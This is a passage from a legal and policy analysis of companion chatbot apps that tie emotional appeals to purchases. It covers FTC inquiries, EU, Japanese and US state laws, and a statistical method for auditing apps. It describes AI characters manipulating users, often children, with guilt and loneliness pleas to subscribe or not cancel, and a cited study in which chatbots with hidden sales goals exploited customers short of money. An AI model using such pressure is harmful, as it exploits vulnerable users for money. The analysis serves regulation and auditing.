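The FTC (2025) listed "how you monetize user engagement" first among the subjects in its cover letter. It also asked how the companies generate replies, develop and approve characters, and test for negative effects before and after release. Honest answers could settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether the team that writes a character's personality also has a revenue target.

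The list of recipients is a weakness because it includes the largest technology companies but none of the makers of the five apps in the Dublin study. Of the seven recipients, Character.AI comes closest to relying on its characters for income, and its attempts to do so were still fairly new when the orders went out.

Any published findings may also be vague. In the letter, the FTC promises to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, so the public might learn that some companies test emotional messages but not which ones. More than a year later, the FTC doesn't appear to have published results. The companies' answers could still lead to an investigation.

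### State lawsuits and the Italian fine

State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer laws, many of which resemble Section 5. Their suits against Character.AI and OpenAI have so far concentrated on safety and privacy. Kentucky, which in January 2026 became the first state to sue Character.AI, bases its case mainly on danger to children and how the company handles their data. A state can seek penalties in such a case, or argue that the company profited from keeping children engaged, but neither is a claim that a character's pleas led users to buy things they otherwise wouldn't have bought.

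These suits understandably focus on safety, since a child's death is a far more serious harm than an unwanted subscription. As a result, they may end without a court considering how characters persuade users to spend money. Courts are especially likely to overlook spending by adults.

Europe's best-known penalty against a companion app wasn't about spending either. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million, two years after ordering it to stop processing Italians' data through its app Replika. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, given them an inadequate privacy notice and failed to check their ages. The authority could apply only data protection law. A complaint that Replika's characters pressed Italians to subscribe would go to the competition authority, which enforces the rules on unfair commercial practices.

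### Europe's ban on aggressive selling

Those rules come from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive bans aggressive practices as well as misleading ones, so a regulator can object to pressure even if everything the seller said was true. Section 5 does not state this as clearly.

Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without force or the threat of it. The decisions covered include keeping a product or ending a contract, so the test applies to a plea to a subscriber who wants to cancel as well as to a plea to a free user.

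For the line "I'll be so lonely tonight unless you subscribe", the argument depends on whether the company has a position of power over the user. The company controls the character, its memory of the user and the price of continuing. That could well be enough if the user has talked to the same character every night for a year, but probably not if they downloaded the app that morning, when one sad line would be unlikely to impair the average person's freedom to refuse.

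If a company could reasonably foresee that a practice would mainly affect a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of their age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity, regulators judge the practice by its likely effect on an average member of that group. Loneliness is not on that list, but the Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as illustrative.

Article 9 lists factors that make a practice more likely to be aggressive. One is exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, if the trader is aware of it. A user may tell a companion character about a divorce, and the app may store that fact and give it to the model before the character's next plea. The company could say that none of its staff read the message and that it therefore wasn't aware of the divorce. Accepting this argument would reward companies for automating the pressure, but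 the directive was written with human salespeople in mind, and its wording leaves room for the argument.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so regulators don't have to prove any effect on buyers. Two entries are relevant.

Point 28 bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade adults to buy it for them. European authorities relied on it in their action against Star Stable. A character that tells a child, "Buy me the blue coat!" would probably break this rule. The rule would be harder to apply to a character that only says it is cold beside a shop full of coats, because it never tells the child to buy anything. The children's apps that advocates complained about to the FTC in 2018 used both direct and indirect appeals. Banning only direct appeals would give designers a reason to make characters hint.

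Point 30 bans a trader from explicitly telling consumers that its job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. A companion character's plea is similar because it also makes the buyer responsible for someone else's suffering. The ban doesn't literally apply to the character, which isn't the trader and has no livelihood. But it shows that European lawmakers had already judged this kind of appeal unacceptable, even when it is true.

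Consumers harmed by an unfair practice have had a right to remedies since 2022, including a price reduction or an end to the contract where appropriate. No decision under the directive appears to have dealt with a companion character's emotional appeals, so how far it covers them is still open to interpretation.

### Japan's rules on romance and sales

Japan has legislated specifically against selling through romantic feelings, a practice known as *dēto shōhō*, or "date sales". A salesperson meets someone, often through a dating service, lets them fall in love, and then asks them to buy something such as jewellery or an investment apartment.

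An amendment to the Consumer Contract Act, in force since June 2019, lets buyers cancel contracts made this way. The provision, now Article 4, paragraph 3, item 6, has several conditions, and a companion app fits some of them better than others.

| Condition in the Act | A companion app |
|---|---|
| The buyer has little experience of social life | True of some users; experience counts, not just age |
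| The buyer has romantic or other warm feelings for the person making the sales pitch | Often true, but the Act assumes a person |
| The buyer wrongly believes that this person feels the same | Difficult to show if the user knows the character is software |
| The seller knows this and takes advantage of it | The company might know from stored conversations |
| The seller says the relationship will break down without the contract | True of a threat to leave or be deleted; doubtful for "I'll be lonely" |

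The buyer must also have been distressed by the pitch and have agreed to the contract because of it. If all the conditions are met, the buyer can cancel and recover the money, normally within a year of the pressure ending and no later than five years after the contract.

The third condition is the main obstacle because, like the FTC's dating cases, it protects people who are wrong about another person's feelings. A companion user who says, "I know she isn't real, but I couldn't bear to upset her" has not made that mistake. Someone who sincerely believes the character loves them might qualify, but a court would still have to treat the character as the company's way of making a sales pitch.

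In 2025 Japan added rules for host clubs, where male hosts entertain women who pay for drinks at very high prices. Some customers had run up debts they couldn't repay, and some had been pushed into sex work to cover them. The amended Entertainment Business Act took effect on June 28, 2025. It prohibits clubs from exploiting a customer's mistaken belief that a host returns their affection by making either of two kinds of statement:

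- that the relationship will end unless the customer buys food, drink or entertainment
- that the customer has to buy in order to save the host from demotion or another setback at work

The law lets hosts flirt and customers enjoy it, and prohibits only tying affection to the bill. The line between an expressed want and monetized emotional pressure is nearly the same. The rule about demotion is the closest parallel in any of these laws to a character that will suffer unless the user pays.

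The host club rules are also broader than the Consumer Contract Act in that they don't require the customer to lack social experience. Authorities can enforce them against a club's licence, so a customer who is still in love with a host doesn't have to start the process. But the rules cover only licensed entertainment businesses, which don't include phone apps. To extend them to companion apps, lawmakers would have to drop the requirement of a mistaken belief or accept that customers can be manipulated by affection they know is simulated.

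### Cancelling a subscription in the United States

For many companion-app customers, the most usable American law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which has nothing to do with affection. It covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. Before charging, the seller must clearly disclose all important terms and get the customer's express informed consent. It must also provide a simple way to stop the charges. In its complaint against the homework-help company Chegg, the FTC summarized these as requirements for "disclosure, consent, and cancellation".

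In October 2024 the FTC adopted a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The letter about Shapes cites that rule, but its argument under ROSCA doesn't depend on it. The FTC has since begun work on a replacement.

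The agency has kept suing under ROSCA in the meantime. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over Prime memberships. In April 2026, Adobe accepted a final court order in a case about a hidden termination fee and difficult cancellation. A case against the owner of LA Fitness gyms was still in its early stages in mid-2026.

The action most relevant to app companies came in June 2026, when the FTC sued a network of 15 firms known as Genesis Tech over misleading free trials, cheap introductory offers and the lack of a simple way to cancel. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC freezes sprawling subscription enterprise built on Cyprus and Delaware shells*, reports that a court froze the network, whose apps include the astrology app Nebula and the fitness app MadMuscles. The FTC (2026) notes in its complaint that Genesis Tech claims to have reached more than a billion users with dozens of products.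 The court issued its first order two days after the complaint was filed, so an app company based abroad can't assume that American enforcement will be slow.

The vague instructions for unsubscribing in four of the five Dublin apps don't automatically break the law, particularly when a customer can cancel in the phone's settings, but they are the kind of evidence used in ROSCA cases. Nomi's plea to stay differs because the character could not prevent the cancellation.

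That would change if users had to cancel by telling the character they were leaving, because every plea would then become a step in the cancellation process. Cancellation might still be simple if the character gave one sad reply and a working button followed. If the character asked for reasons, cried and then offered a discount, the process would look more like the obstacles the FTC has challenged elsewhere.

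California has had a more specific rule since July 2025. A business that responds to an online cancellation request with a discount or a warning about what the customer will lose must also show a prominent button that completes the cancellation. A character could still say it was heartbroken, but the user could press the button without answering. The rule would not cover a notification a week later in which the character says it misses the user and hopes they will subscribe again. To act against that message under federal law, the FTC would have to show that it was deceptive or unfair. Washington State, however, has passed a law aimed specifically at companion chatbots.

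## Laws written for companion chatbots

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to children in the state to take reasonable measures against requests for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship with the AI companion". The governor signed it in late March 2026, and the requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027. The general law on deception might require a regulator to show that users believed the character had feelings, but HB 2225 requires no such proof.

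The purchase clause is the last of eight "manipulative engagement techniques" in the law. Another is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave. The rest include excessive praise, imitating a romantic partner and encouraging children to keep things from their parents. Because the list begins with "including", a court could add a technique that isn't on it, as long as it causes the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user.

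### Who has to comply, and what they must know

HB 2225 applies to any AI system that responds in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The company doesn't have to sell it as a companion, so the law may also cover tutors and general assistants, as Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Video-game characters are exempt only if they can't talk about anything outside the game, so Linky's characters wouldn't be exempt just because it has a game centre. The boundary with customer-service bots is less clear, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, since those can also remember customers and personalize their replies.

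Responsibility lies with the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available in the state or controls access to it. A platform that hosts a jealous persona is the operator even if one of its users wrote the persona.

The rules on manipulation apply if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". A company that never asks for ages may avoid the first condition. The second would be harder to avoid for an app full of cartoon classmates, but Gluck notes that the law doesn't define "directed to minors" or authorize anyone to write rules explaining it. Read literally, the law would also protect an adult who used a chatbot directed to minors. For adults on other companion apps, the law requires a notice at the start and every three hours that the character is artificial, and a protocol for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm.

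The company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent such requests, but it need not guarantee that none occur. If it instructs the model not to make them, tests the results and fixes the problems it finds, it may comply even if the model still makes one. The company would not have this defense if its own persona prompt told the character to beg for a subscription.

A violation automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can sue, and so can people who have lost money or property because of it. That makes the purchase clause easier for a family to enforce than the clause on distress, because a $9.99 payment is a loss of money and the Act doesn't compensate people for distress. A court can triple the damages, bringing the award for that payment to $29.97, plus legal fees. Few families would sue over that on their own,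 so most of the pressure on companies will probably come from the attorney general or class actions.

### Four sales pitches under the Washington law

The table shows how the two most relevant clauses would probably apply to four kinds of pressure if the operator knows that the user is 15. No court has interpreted either clause yet.

| What the user sees | Does the purchase clause apply? | Does the distress clause apply? |
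|---|---|---|
| "I'll disappear unless you subscribe" | Yes | Only if the user was trying to leave |
| "I'd love that dress" | Probably not | No |
| A sad face beside a price | Doubtful | Only if the user was trying to leave |
| "Please don't, I'd miss you", when the user cancels a subscription | Arguable | Not clearly |

A chatbot that says "I'll disappear unless you subscribe" is asking for money and making the relationship depend on it, which is what the purchase clause describes. The clause would apply even if the statement were true because the company deletes the characters of people who stop paying, since the clause is about how the request is framed. A billing notice that reads "Your plan ends on Friday" should be safe because it doesn't mention the relationship. "Renew to keep your memories with Luna" is much closer to violating the clause.

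A character that says "I'd love that dress" is asking for a gift, but a child can ignore the request without losing the relationship. "You never get me anything any more" would be riskier for the company because it hints that the relationship is suffering. The attorney general could also argue that constant requests for presents belong on the open-ended list because they prolong an emotional relationship. That argument might work against a character that asked every day, but a single remark about a dress seems too mild.

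The sad face is difficult for a different reason. It includes no stated reason to pay, and the app's ordinary software may have drawn it without the chatbot. The distress clause would fit better if the same face appeared when a child pressed "delete account", because a picture can simulate sadness just as a sentence can.

The clause on distress applies when a user wants to end a conversation, reduce usage time or delete an account. It doesn't list cancelling a paid plan, a source of much of companion apps' revenue, and someone who switches to the free version may intend to chat as much as before. The Dublin testers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, so Nomi's reply, "please don't go", would probably have broken the rule if it had been sent to a known minor. A child who mentioned only the subscription might lawfully get the same reply. A lawyer could argue under the purchase clause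 that "I'd miss you" implies the friendship will end when the payments do, but the company could defeat that argument by having the character add that they can still talk for free. Legislators could cover these cases by adding "cancel a paid subscription" to the clause's list of triggers.

Most of the documented selling in companion apps is closer to the dress example than to the threat. When Replika's character said "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together", it expressed a hope and attached no condition. When the Center for Democracy & Technology catalogued chatbots' dark patterns in May 2026, it found no chatbot that made people pay to avoid losing something they already had. The purchase clause therefore targets a practice that researchers have rarely seen, and it does not cover most of the milder versions.

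### Similar clauses in Connecticut and Georgia

At least two other states passed purchase clauses in 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also known as SB 5, prohibits a company from offering a companion to a minor unless it has measures to stop the character from soliciting a gift or purchase by indicating that it is necessary to maintain the relationship. Those measures must meet or exceed industry standards, but the industry has few, so the requirement could be weak. The act's companion rules take effect on the same day as Washington's.

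Connecticut expects companies to notice more about a user's age. Its rules apply when the operator knows or "has reason to believe" that the user is under 18, so repeated mentions of ninth-grade homework may be enough. But the rules cover only manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction" with the companion, while Washington's wording is about what a technique causes. That difference could matter when a model produces a plea that nobody at the company planned. A company might also argue that its character's request for money was intended to raise revenue, not to extend the conversation. A court might well answer that a payment "to maintain the relationship" is by definition meant to extend it.

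SB 5 also restricts how companies train their characters, requiring measures against optimizing engagement in ways that disregard its other rules. A reward model that learned to favour replies in which the character sounds lonely could therefore be a problem for the company, even if nobody intended it.

One part of the Connecticut law helps adults who pay. Since October 1, 2026, companies selling AI subscriptions have had to tell customers in writing about limits on the service and whether the company can reduce or remove features. If this rule had existed in 2023, Replika would have had to tell subscribers that it could remove erotic roleplay. The rule does not restrict a character's pleas. Only the attorney general can enforce it and the law's rules on companion chatbots.

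The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* takes effect on July 1, 2027. It restricts soliciting "gifts, premium purchases, or expenditures framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" from minors. Its clause on simulated distress also applies when a user tries to turn off notifications, which Washington's doesn't mention. Like Washington's, it doesn't mention cancelling a subscription.

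Georgia's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day counts separately for each affected user. A company that knowingly let a character press 100 children for money every day for 30 days could face a maximum penalty of $30 million for 3,000 violations. The attorney general can give a first-time offender 30 days to fix the problem, unless the case involves knowing misconduct or certain serious harms.

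Georgia's definition of a companion may exclude some apps. To qualify, a system must remember the user, sustain a personal dialogue and ask emotional questions that the user didn't prompt. A character that waits for the user to bring up feelings might not meet the last condition, even if it then asks the user for many things.

### Rewards, emotional appeals and the laws without a purchase clause

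*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September. The table compares the main laws on the points that matter for spending. "Yes" means the law restricts the practice when the user is a minor, subject to each law's rules on what the company must know.

| Law | Distress when the user leaves | Rewards for engagement | Purchases "necessary" to the relationship | Enforcement set out in the law |
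|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Yes | No specific rule | Yes | State consumer protection act, including private suits |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Yes | No specific rule | Yes | Attorney general |
| Georgia SB 540 | Yes | Yes, if unpredictable | Yes | Attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Yes | Yes, on any schedule | No specific rule | Private suits |
| New York S 9051-B | Yes, as an emotional appeal | No specific rule | No specific rule | Attorney general |
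| California SB 243 | No | No | No | Private suits |

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to covering a character that reacts with delight to one gift and indifference to the next. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximize their time on the app. The rule covers rewards "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so it could also apply to coins given for daily logins. Unlike a gambling law, it doesn't require the user to have staked anything. But anyone who sued would need evidence of both a system and its purpose, and there may be neither if the character's moods vary because the model is erratic.

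Oregon also restricts statements to minors that simulate "emotional dependence on the user", whether or not the user is leaving. "I'll be so lonely tonight unless you subscribe" could break that rule, even though the rule doesn't mention purchases. People who lose money or suffer another injury can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so someone who paid $9.99 for a subscription has more reason to sue in Oregon than in Washington.

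A Colorado law bans giving known minors points or rewards to encourage engagement and requires technically feasible measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does not limit emotional pressure, rewards or purchases. It mainly covers telling users that the chatbot is artificial, sexual content for minors and responses to suicidal thoughts. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California's governor signed a newer law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. Auditors could eventually ask whether characters press children for money, but Levy's account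 does not indicate that the law requires this.

New York has two laws. The older one, which took effect in November 2025, requires crisis protocols and regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI. The newer one, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), became law on October 28, 2026, and goes much further than Washington's. It restricts any output suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, along with flattery, "emotional appeals" and claims of a personal relationship. It has no clause about purchases, but it would probably cover three of the four examples above, including "I'd love that dress", which implies that the chatbot has emotions. Whether it would cover the sad face depends on whether the face counts as the chatbot's output.

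The same law limits the use of memory. For the users it protects, the chatbot may not draw on personal or health information that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. For example, if a girl told a character last month about her parents' divorce, the character couldn't mention it just before asking her to stay.

Companies may offer the restricted features only to users they have verified as adults. By default, then, an unverified adult in New York gets a chatbot that doesn't claim to miss them. Once the adult passes the check, the company can turn on all the restricted features, including the pleas. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court can order the company to hand over its profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Under the bill's text, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot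 Features for Minors* (2026) notes that an approval memo attached to the bill may change that date.

### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator included adults from the start. In December 2025 it published draft rules on human-like interactive AI that would ban setting "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. A plea that leads someone to spend rent money on a character's wardrobe would fit that description fairly well, but the wording is broad, so much would depend on how officials interpret "unreasonable". The draft would also stop companies from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional-companionship service, and let parents block a child's top-ups. China has since issued final measures, and their wording governs what companies such as MiniMax must do in China.

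The European Union's AI Act also protects adults, but only against severe cases. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if several further conditions are met:

1. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
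3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

One $9.99 subscription won't meet the last condition. A character that talks a bereaved user into spending $8,000 over a winter might, because financial harm can count under the European Commission's 2025 guidance on the ban. The guidance also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the Act's preamble says that ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulative. Companies would rely on both points, but a lack of intent to cause harm would not be a defense, because the preamble says the ban doesn't require such intent.

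Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. The Act's examples of such a situation include extreme poverty. Loneliness fits poorly, since rich and poor people alike can be lonely. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the bans could deter large companies even if regulators seldom enforce them. The EU's law on unfair commercial practices, which does not require significant harm, is a more realistic basis for a case about ordinary subscriptions.

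The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. Under its planned rule on showing real-money prices, a user would see what a character's coat costs, even if the character had said it was cold.

### Objections to the chatbot laws

Several of the new terms are vague. "Excessive praise" may be the vaguest, because it sets no clear limit on how often a chatbot may compliment a teenager. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar problem with "inappropriate emotional dependence" in *SB 5 in Five*, its guide to the Connecticut law. Washington limits its rule to praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", so a character can congratulate a boy on passing an exam. A cautious company might still make its characters colder than the law requires.

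The purchase clause is much easier to apply. An investigator can read a message to find any request for money and the reason given for it. Some cases will be borderline, such as the notice about memories with Luna, but they are no harder than those courts already face in advertising law. Under Washington's law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so the purchase clause would survive a successful challenge to "excessive praise".

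The free speech objection is stronger against some of these laws than others. Gluck thinks Oregon's limits on simulated dependence and romance may raise First Amendment concerns, since they control what a chatbot may express. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down a California ban on selling violent ones to children. A company could argue that a chatbot's sad character is fiction too, and should be protected in the same way. New York's law looks especially open to this objection, because it restricts a chatbot from playing almost any character with feelings, even in a story that a 16-year-old asked for.

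Requests for payment have weaker protection. American courts allow governments to ban misleading commercial speech, and to regulate other commercial speech if the rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A state could defend the purchase clause by pointing out that the clause itself still allows the character to express loneliness, jealousy or love, and only bars using those feelings in a sales pitch. The company's best answer would be that the request for money is part of the fiction, but that is harder to argue when the user's real credit card is charged.

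Critics and legislators disagree most sharply about age checks. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council of New York State objects that the bill defines a minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18 but requires the company to check everyone's age. The signed law keeps both provisions. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, lists age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have carried over from social media. People may also dislike proving their age to an app that holds their most private conversations.

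To make age checks less intrusive, New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. The drawback of not requiring age checks, as in Washington, is that a company that knows less about its users has fewer duties, unless its chatbot is directed to minors.

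Companies and legislators could avoid the choice for pleas about money. If a company stopped its characters from tying the relationship to payment with any user, it could comply with the purchase clause without knowing anyone's age. The same approach wouldn't work for everything on the Washington list, because banning romantic characters for everyone would end a large part of the industry.

Ambrose also warns of a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and some requirements do differ. Washington requires that children be reminded every hour that the character is artificial, while Oregon requires a reminder every three hours. But the purchase clauses are a poor example of the problem, because the three states use nearly the same words and a company could follow the strictest version everywhere.

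A commentator for the privacy professionals' association IAPP suggests in *A View from DC* that such bills "seek to regulate loneliness" and to decide what a healthy synthetic relationship looks like. That fairly describes New York's law and Washington's rules on praise and romance. But legislators can stop a character from charging a child for its company without deciding what a healthy relationship is.

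All three purchase clauses stop applying when a user turns 18, so they leave out most of the people who pay. Most adult users of companion apps are under 25. Adults get reminders that the character is artificial, but these may do little for users who already know that and feel guilty anyway. In Washington, an adult can still sue under the general consumer protection act, but would have to prove that the plea was unfair or deceptive. The new law presumes this when the user is a child.

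Legislators have a reasonable argument for limiting these rules to minors, since adults may spend their money as they like and some deliberately choose a needy character. That argument supports letting adults have romantic and even clingy companions. It is a much weaker argument for letting the company charge users to keep a character alive, because adults who enjoy the drama could have it without the charge.

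## How to audit an app for monetized emotional pressure

An investigator can tell from one message that a character told a child to pay or lose the friendship. To find out whether an app routinely sells this way, the investigator has to count how often characters express feelings just before an offer and compare that with similar messages that don't precede one. The comparison is needed because companion characters express feelings often, so some will appear beside a price by chance.

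### Defining appeals and offers

The audit team should write its definitions before opening the app. An emotional appeal can be any message or picture in which the character expresses a want, hurt or fear about what the user will do next. This includes "I'd hate to lose you" but not "I love rainy days." An offer is any screen, button or message that lets the user start, continue or stop paying.

People labelling the recordings should mark emotional appeals and purchase offers separately. If they use a single label such as "manipulative sales pitch", seeing a price may make an ordinary message seem sadder to them. A third label can record whether the character itself brings up the purchase. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) found that an app called EVA AI Girlfriend presented its subscription ads as if they came from the companion. Those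 ads would get the third label, but a sad message followed by an ordinary banner would not.

The definitions should cover pop-ups as well as chat. Brigham and colleagues tested 30 apps, and on two of them, trying to leave a chat opened a pop-up written in the companion's voice, with a plea to stay and a suggestion that leaving would be "cruel". Neither app was among the ten with the most reviews, so an audit of only the biggest apps would have missed both.

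### Test users and key moments

The team then invents several users and writes their messages. The most useful are pairs of users who differ in a single fact. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method on customer-service chatbots. It gave a chatbot a hidden sales goal and messages from two customers who were identical except that one wrote that money was extremely tight and the other that money was not an issue. In one example, an airline's chatbot had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. It recommended the voucher to the customer who was short of money and gave the shortage as the reason.

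An auditor of a companion app could create two test users, one who mentions having had nobody to talk to since a divorce and one who mentions dinner with friends. Each user needs several fresh accounts, some free and some paying, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Scripted users can hold long conversations with a live app. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes how personas chatted with Replika in high-risk scenarios and a language model then labelled the exchanges.

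The scripts should take each account to the moments when a company has the most to gain from a plea, and pair each moment with a similar one where less money is at stake.

| Moment | What the tester does | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low balance | Chats with almost no coins left | Sends the same messages with a full balance |
| Paywall | Asks for a picture that costs money | Asks for a free picture |
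| Refusal | Turns down a paid upgrade | Turns down a free game |
| Goodbye | Says good night the day before a renewal | Says good night the day after it |
| Cancellation | Announces a switch to the free version | Announces a switch to a new phone |
| Return | Comes back after a day away on a free account | Comes back after a day away on a paid one |

The low-balance comparison is especially informative because the testers can randomly choose which accounts run out of coins. If characters plead more with those accounts, either the low balance or chance caused the difference. That result would also suggest that the app gives the model each user's balance.

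### Recording and labelling

Testers should record the whole screen, every notification, the time, the app version, the coin balance and each price. They should also note the type of phone. In Brigham and colleagues' test of Chai, the character tried to send sexually explicit content after the first scripted message on an iPhone, but only after the fifth on an Android phone. The difference may have been chance, but a team that tested only one phone could not have noticed it.

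An editor then cuts the recordings into short clips, such as the character's last five messages before each offer. The editor ends each clip before any offer appears and removes app names and logos. Two people label every clip independently, without being told which app it came from or whether an offer followed. Hiding the offer matters more than hiding the brand, because some labelers may recognize an app from its drawing style.

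The team also needs to measure how well the two people agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most windows contain no appeal, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each find an appeal in 21% of windows, they would agree on about 67% of windows by chance (0.21² + 0.79²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 0.7. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two people reached a kappa of 0.90 when judging whether a reply pushed a product, but only 0.69 when judging whether it exploited the customer's situation. Companion apps may be harder to label, since comforting the user is part of the product.

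The team can check its labellers by mixing in windows whose correct labels it already knows. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulative chatbots, describes such a check. Coders looked at 150 chatbot messages. The researchers had scripted 51 of them to contain a dark pattern and the other 99 to be neutral.

### Appeals before an offer

The main measure is the share of windows just before an offer that contain an emotional appeal, minus the share of matched windows with no offer that contain one. Matched windows come from similar users, at about the same point in the conversation and on similar topics. Without matching, an app that always shows its offer at message 50 could wrongly appear to pressure users, merely because conversations grow more emotional as they go on.

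Suppose the labellers find appeals in 60 of 200 windows before an offer and in 24 of 200 matched windows. The rates are 30% and 12%, a difference of 18 percentage points. The uncertainty comes from the standard error:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.040

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 26 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

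This calculation treats all 400 windows as independent, which they won't be if many come from the same account. Suppose 20 accounts supplied ten offer windows each, and 20 other accounts supplied ten comparison windows each. If windows from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 7 to 29 points. Opening more accounts therefore narrows the interval more than chatting longer on each one.

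Pairs of test users can show whether the app pressures some people more than others. Suppose the 18-point gap comes from lonely users, while contented users hear appeals in 18% of windows before an offer and 12% of other windows, a gap of 6 points. The gap is then 12 points larger for lonely users. With 200 independent windows in each of the four groups, the interval around that 12-point difference would run from about 2 to 22 points, so studying targeting requires a larger audit.

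The team should choose its main comparison in advance. Six moments in each of five apps give 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if no app did anything wrong.

The main measure also misses pleas that come after an offer. Replika's reported line about upgrading "together" someday, for example, came after the user had reached the paywall. The team therefore also needs to count appeals made after a user declines a paid offer and compare them with appeals made after a user declines something free.

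An audit that finds no appeals doesn't show that an app never makes them. If 200 windows contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an app that shows a million offers a month would make an appeal before 15,000 of them.

A large gap shows that appeals cluster before offers, but not that they make anyone pay. The testers buy at scripted points, so their purchases don't measure persuasion. Real users might ignore the appeals or find them annoying. An app with no gap could also earn a great deal from affection spread evenly through every conversation.

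### The experiment only a company can run

To learn whether emotional appeals raise spending, someone has to remove them for some real customers and see whether those customers spend less. Outsiders can't do this because they don't control the app. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, had the same problem. The researchers could make copies without dark patterns of the web pages they had built, but they had no such copies of real websites.

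A company, or a regulator that can get its cooperation, could run the experiment like this:

1. Assign adult users at random to two groups and keep them there throughout.
2. Leave the app unchanged for one group.
3. For the other group, rewrite any emotional appeal that falls within, say, ten messages of an offer, and leave the character's feelings alone the rest of the time.
4. Follow everyone for at least three months, including people who leave.
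5. Compare payments, refunds and cancellations per user, and ask buyers a week later whether they would make the same purchase again.

The long follow-up matters because a plea might only bring forward a purchase the user would have made next month. A third group could keep the emotional messages but see its offers later, at calmer moments. If that group also spent less, the timing of the offers would be part of what raises spending.

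The number of users needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 4% of users pay when the appeals are left in and 3% pay when they are removed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the company needs:

users per group ≈ 7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

An app with millions of users can easily enroll 10,600 of them, but a university would struggle to recruit that many people who might really subscribe. If the appeals raised conversion only from 3% to 3.3%, each group would need about 53,000 users, which a large app could still manage but most small ones could not.

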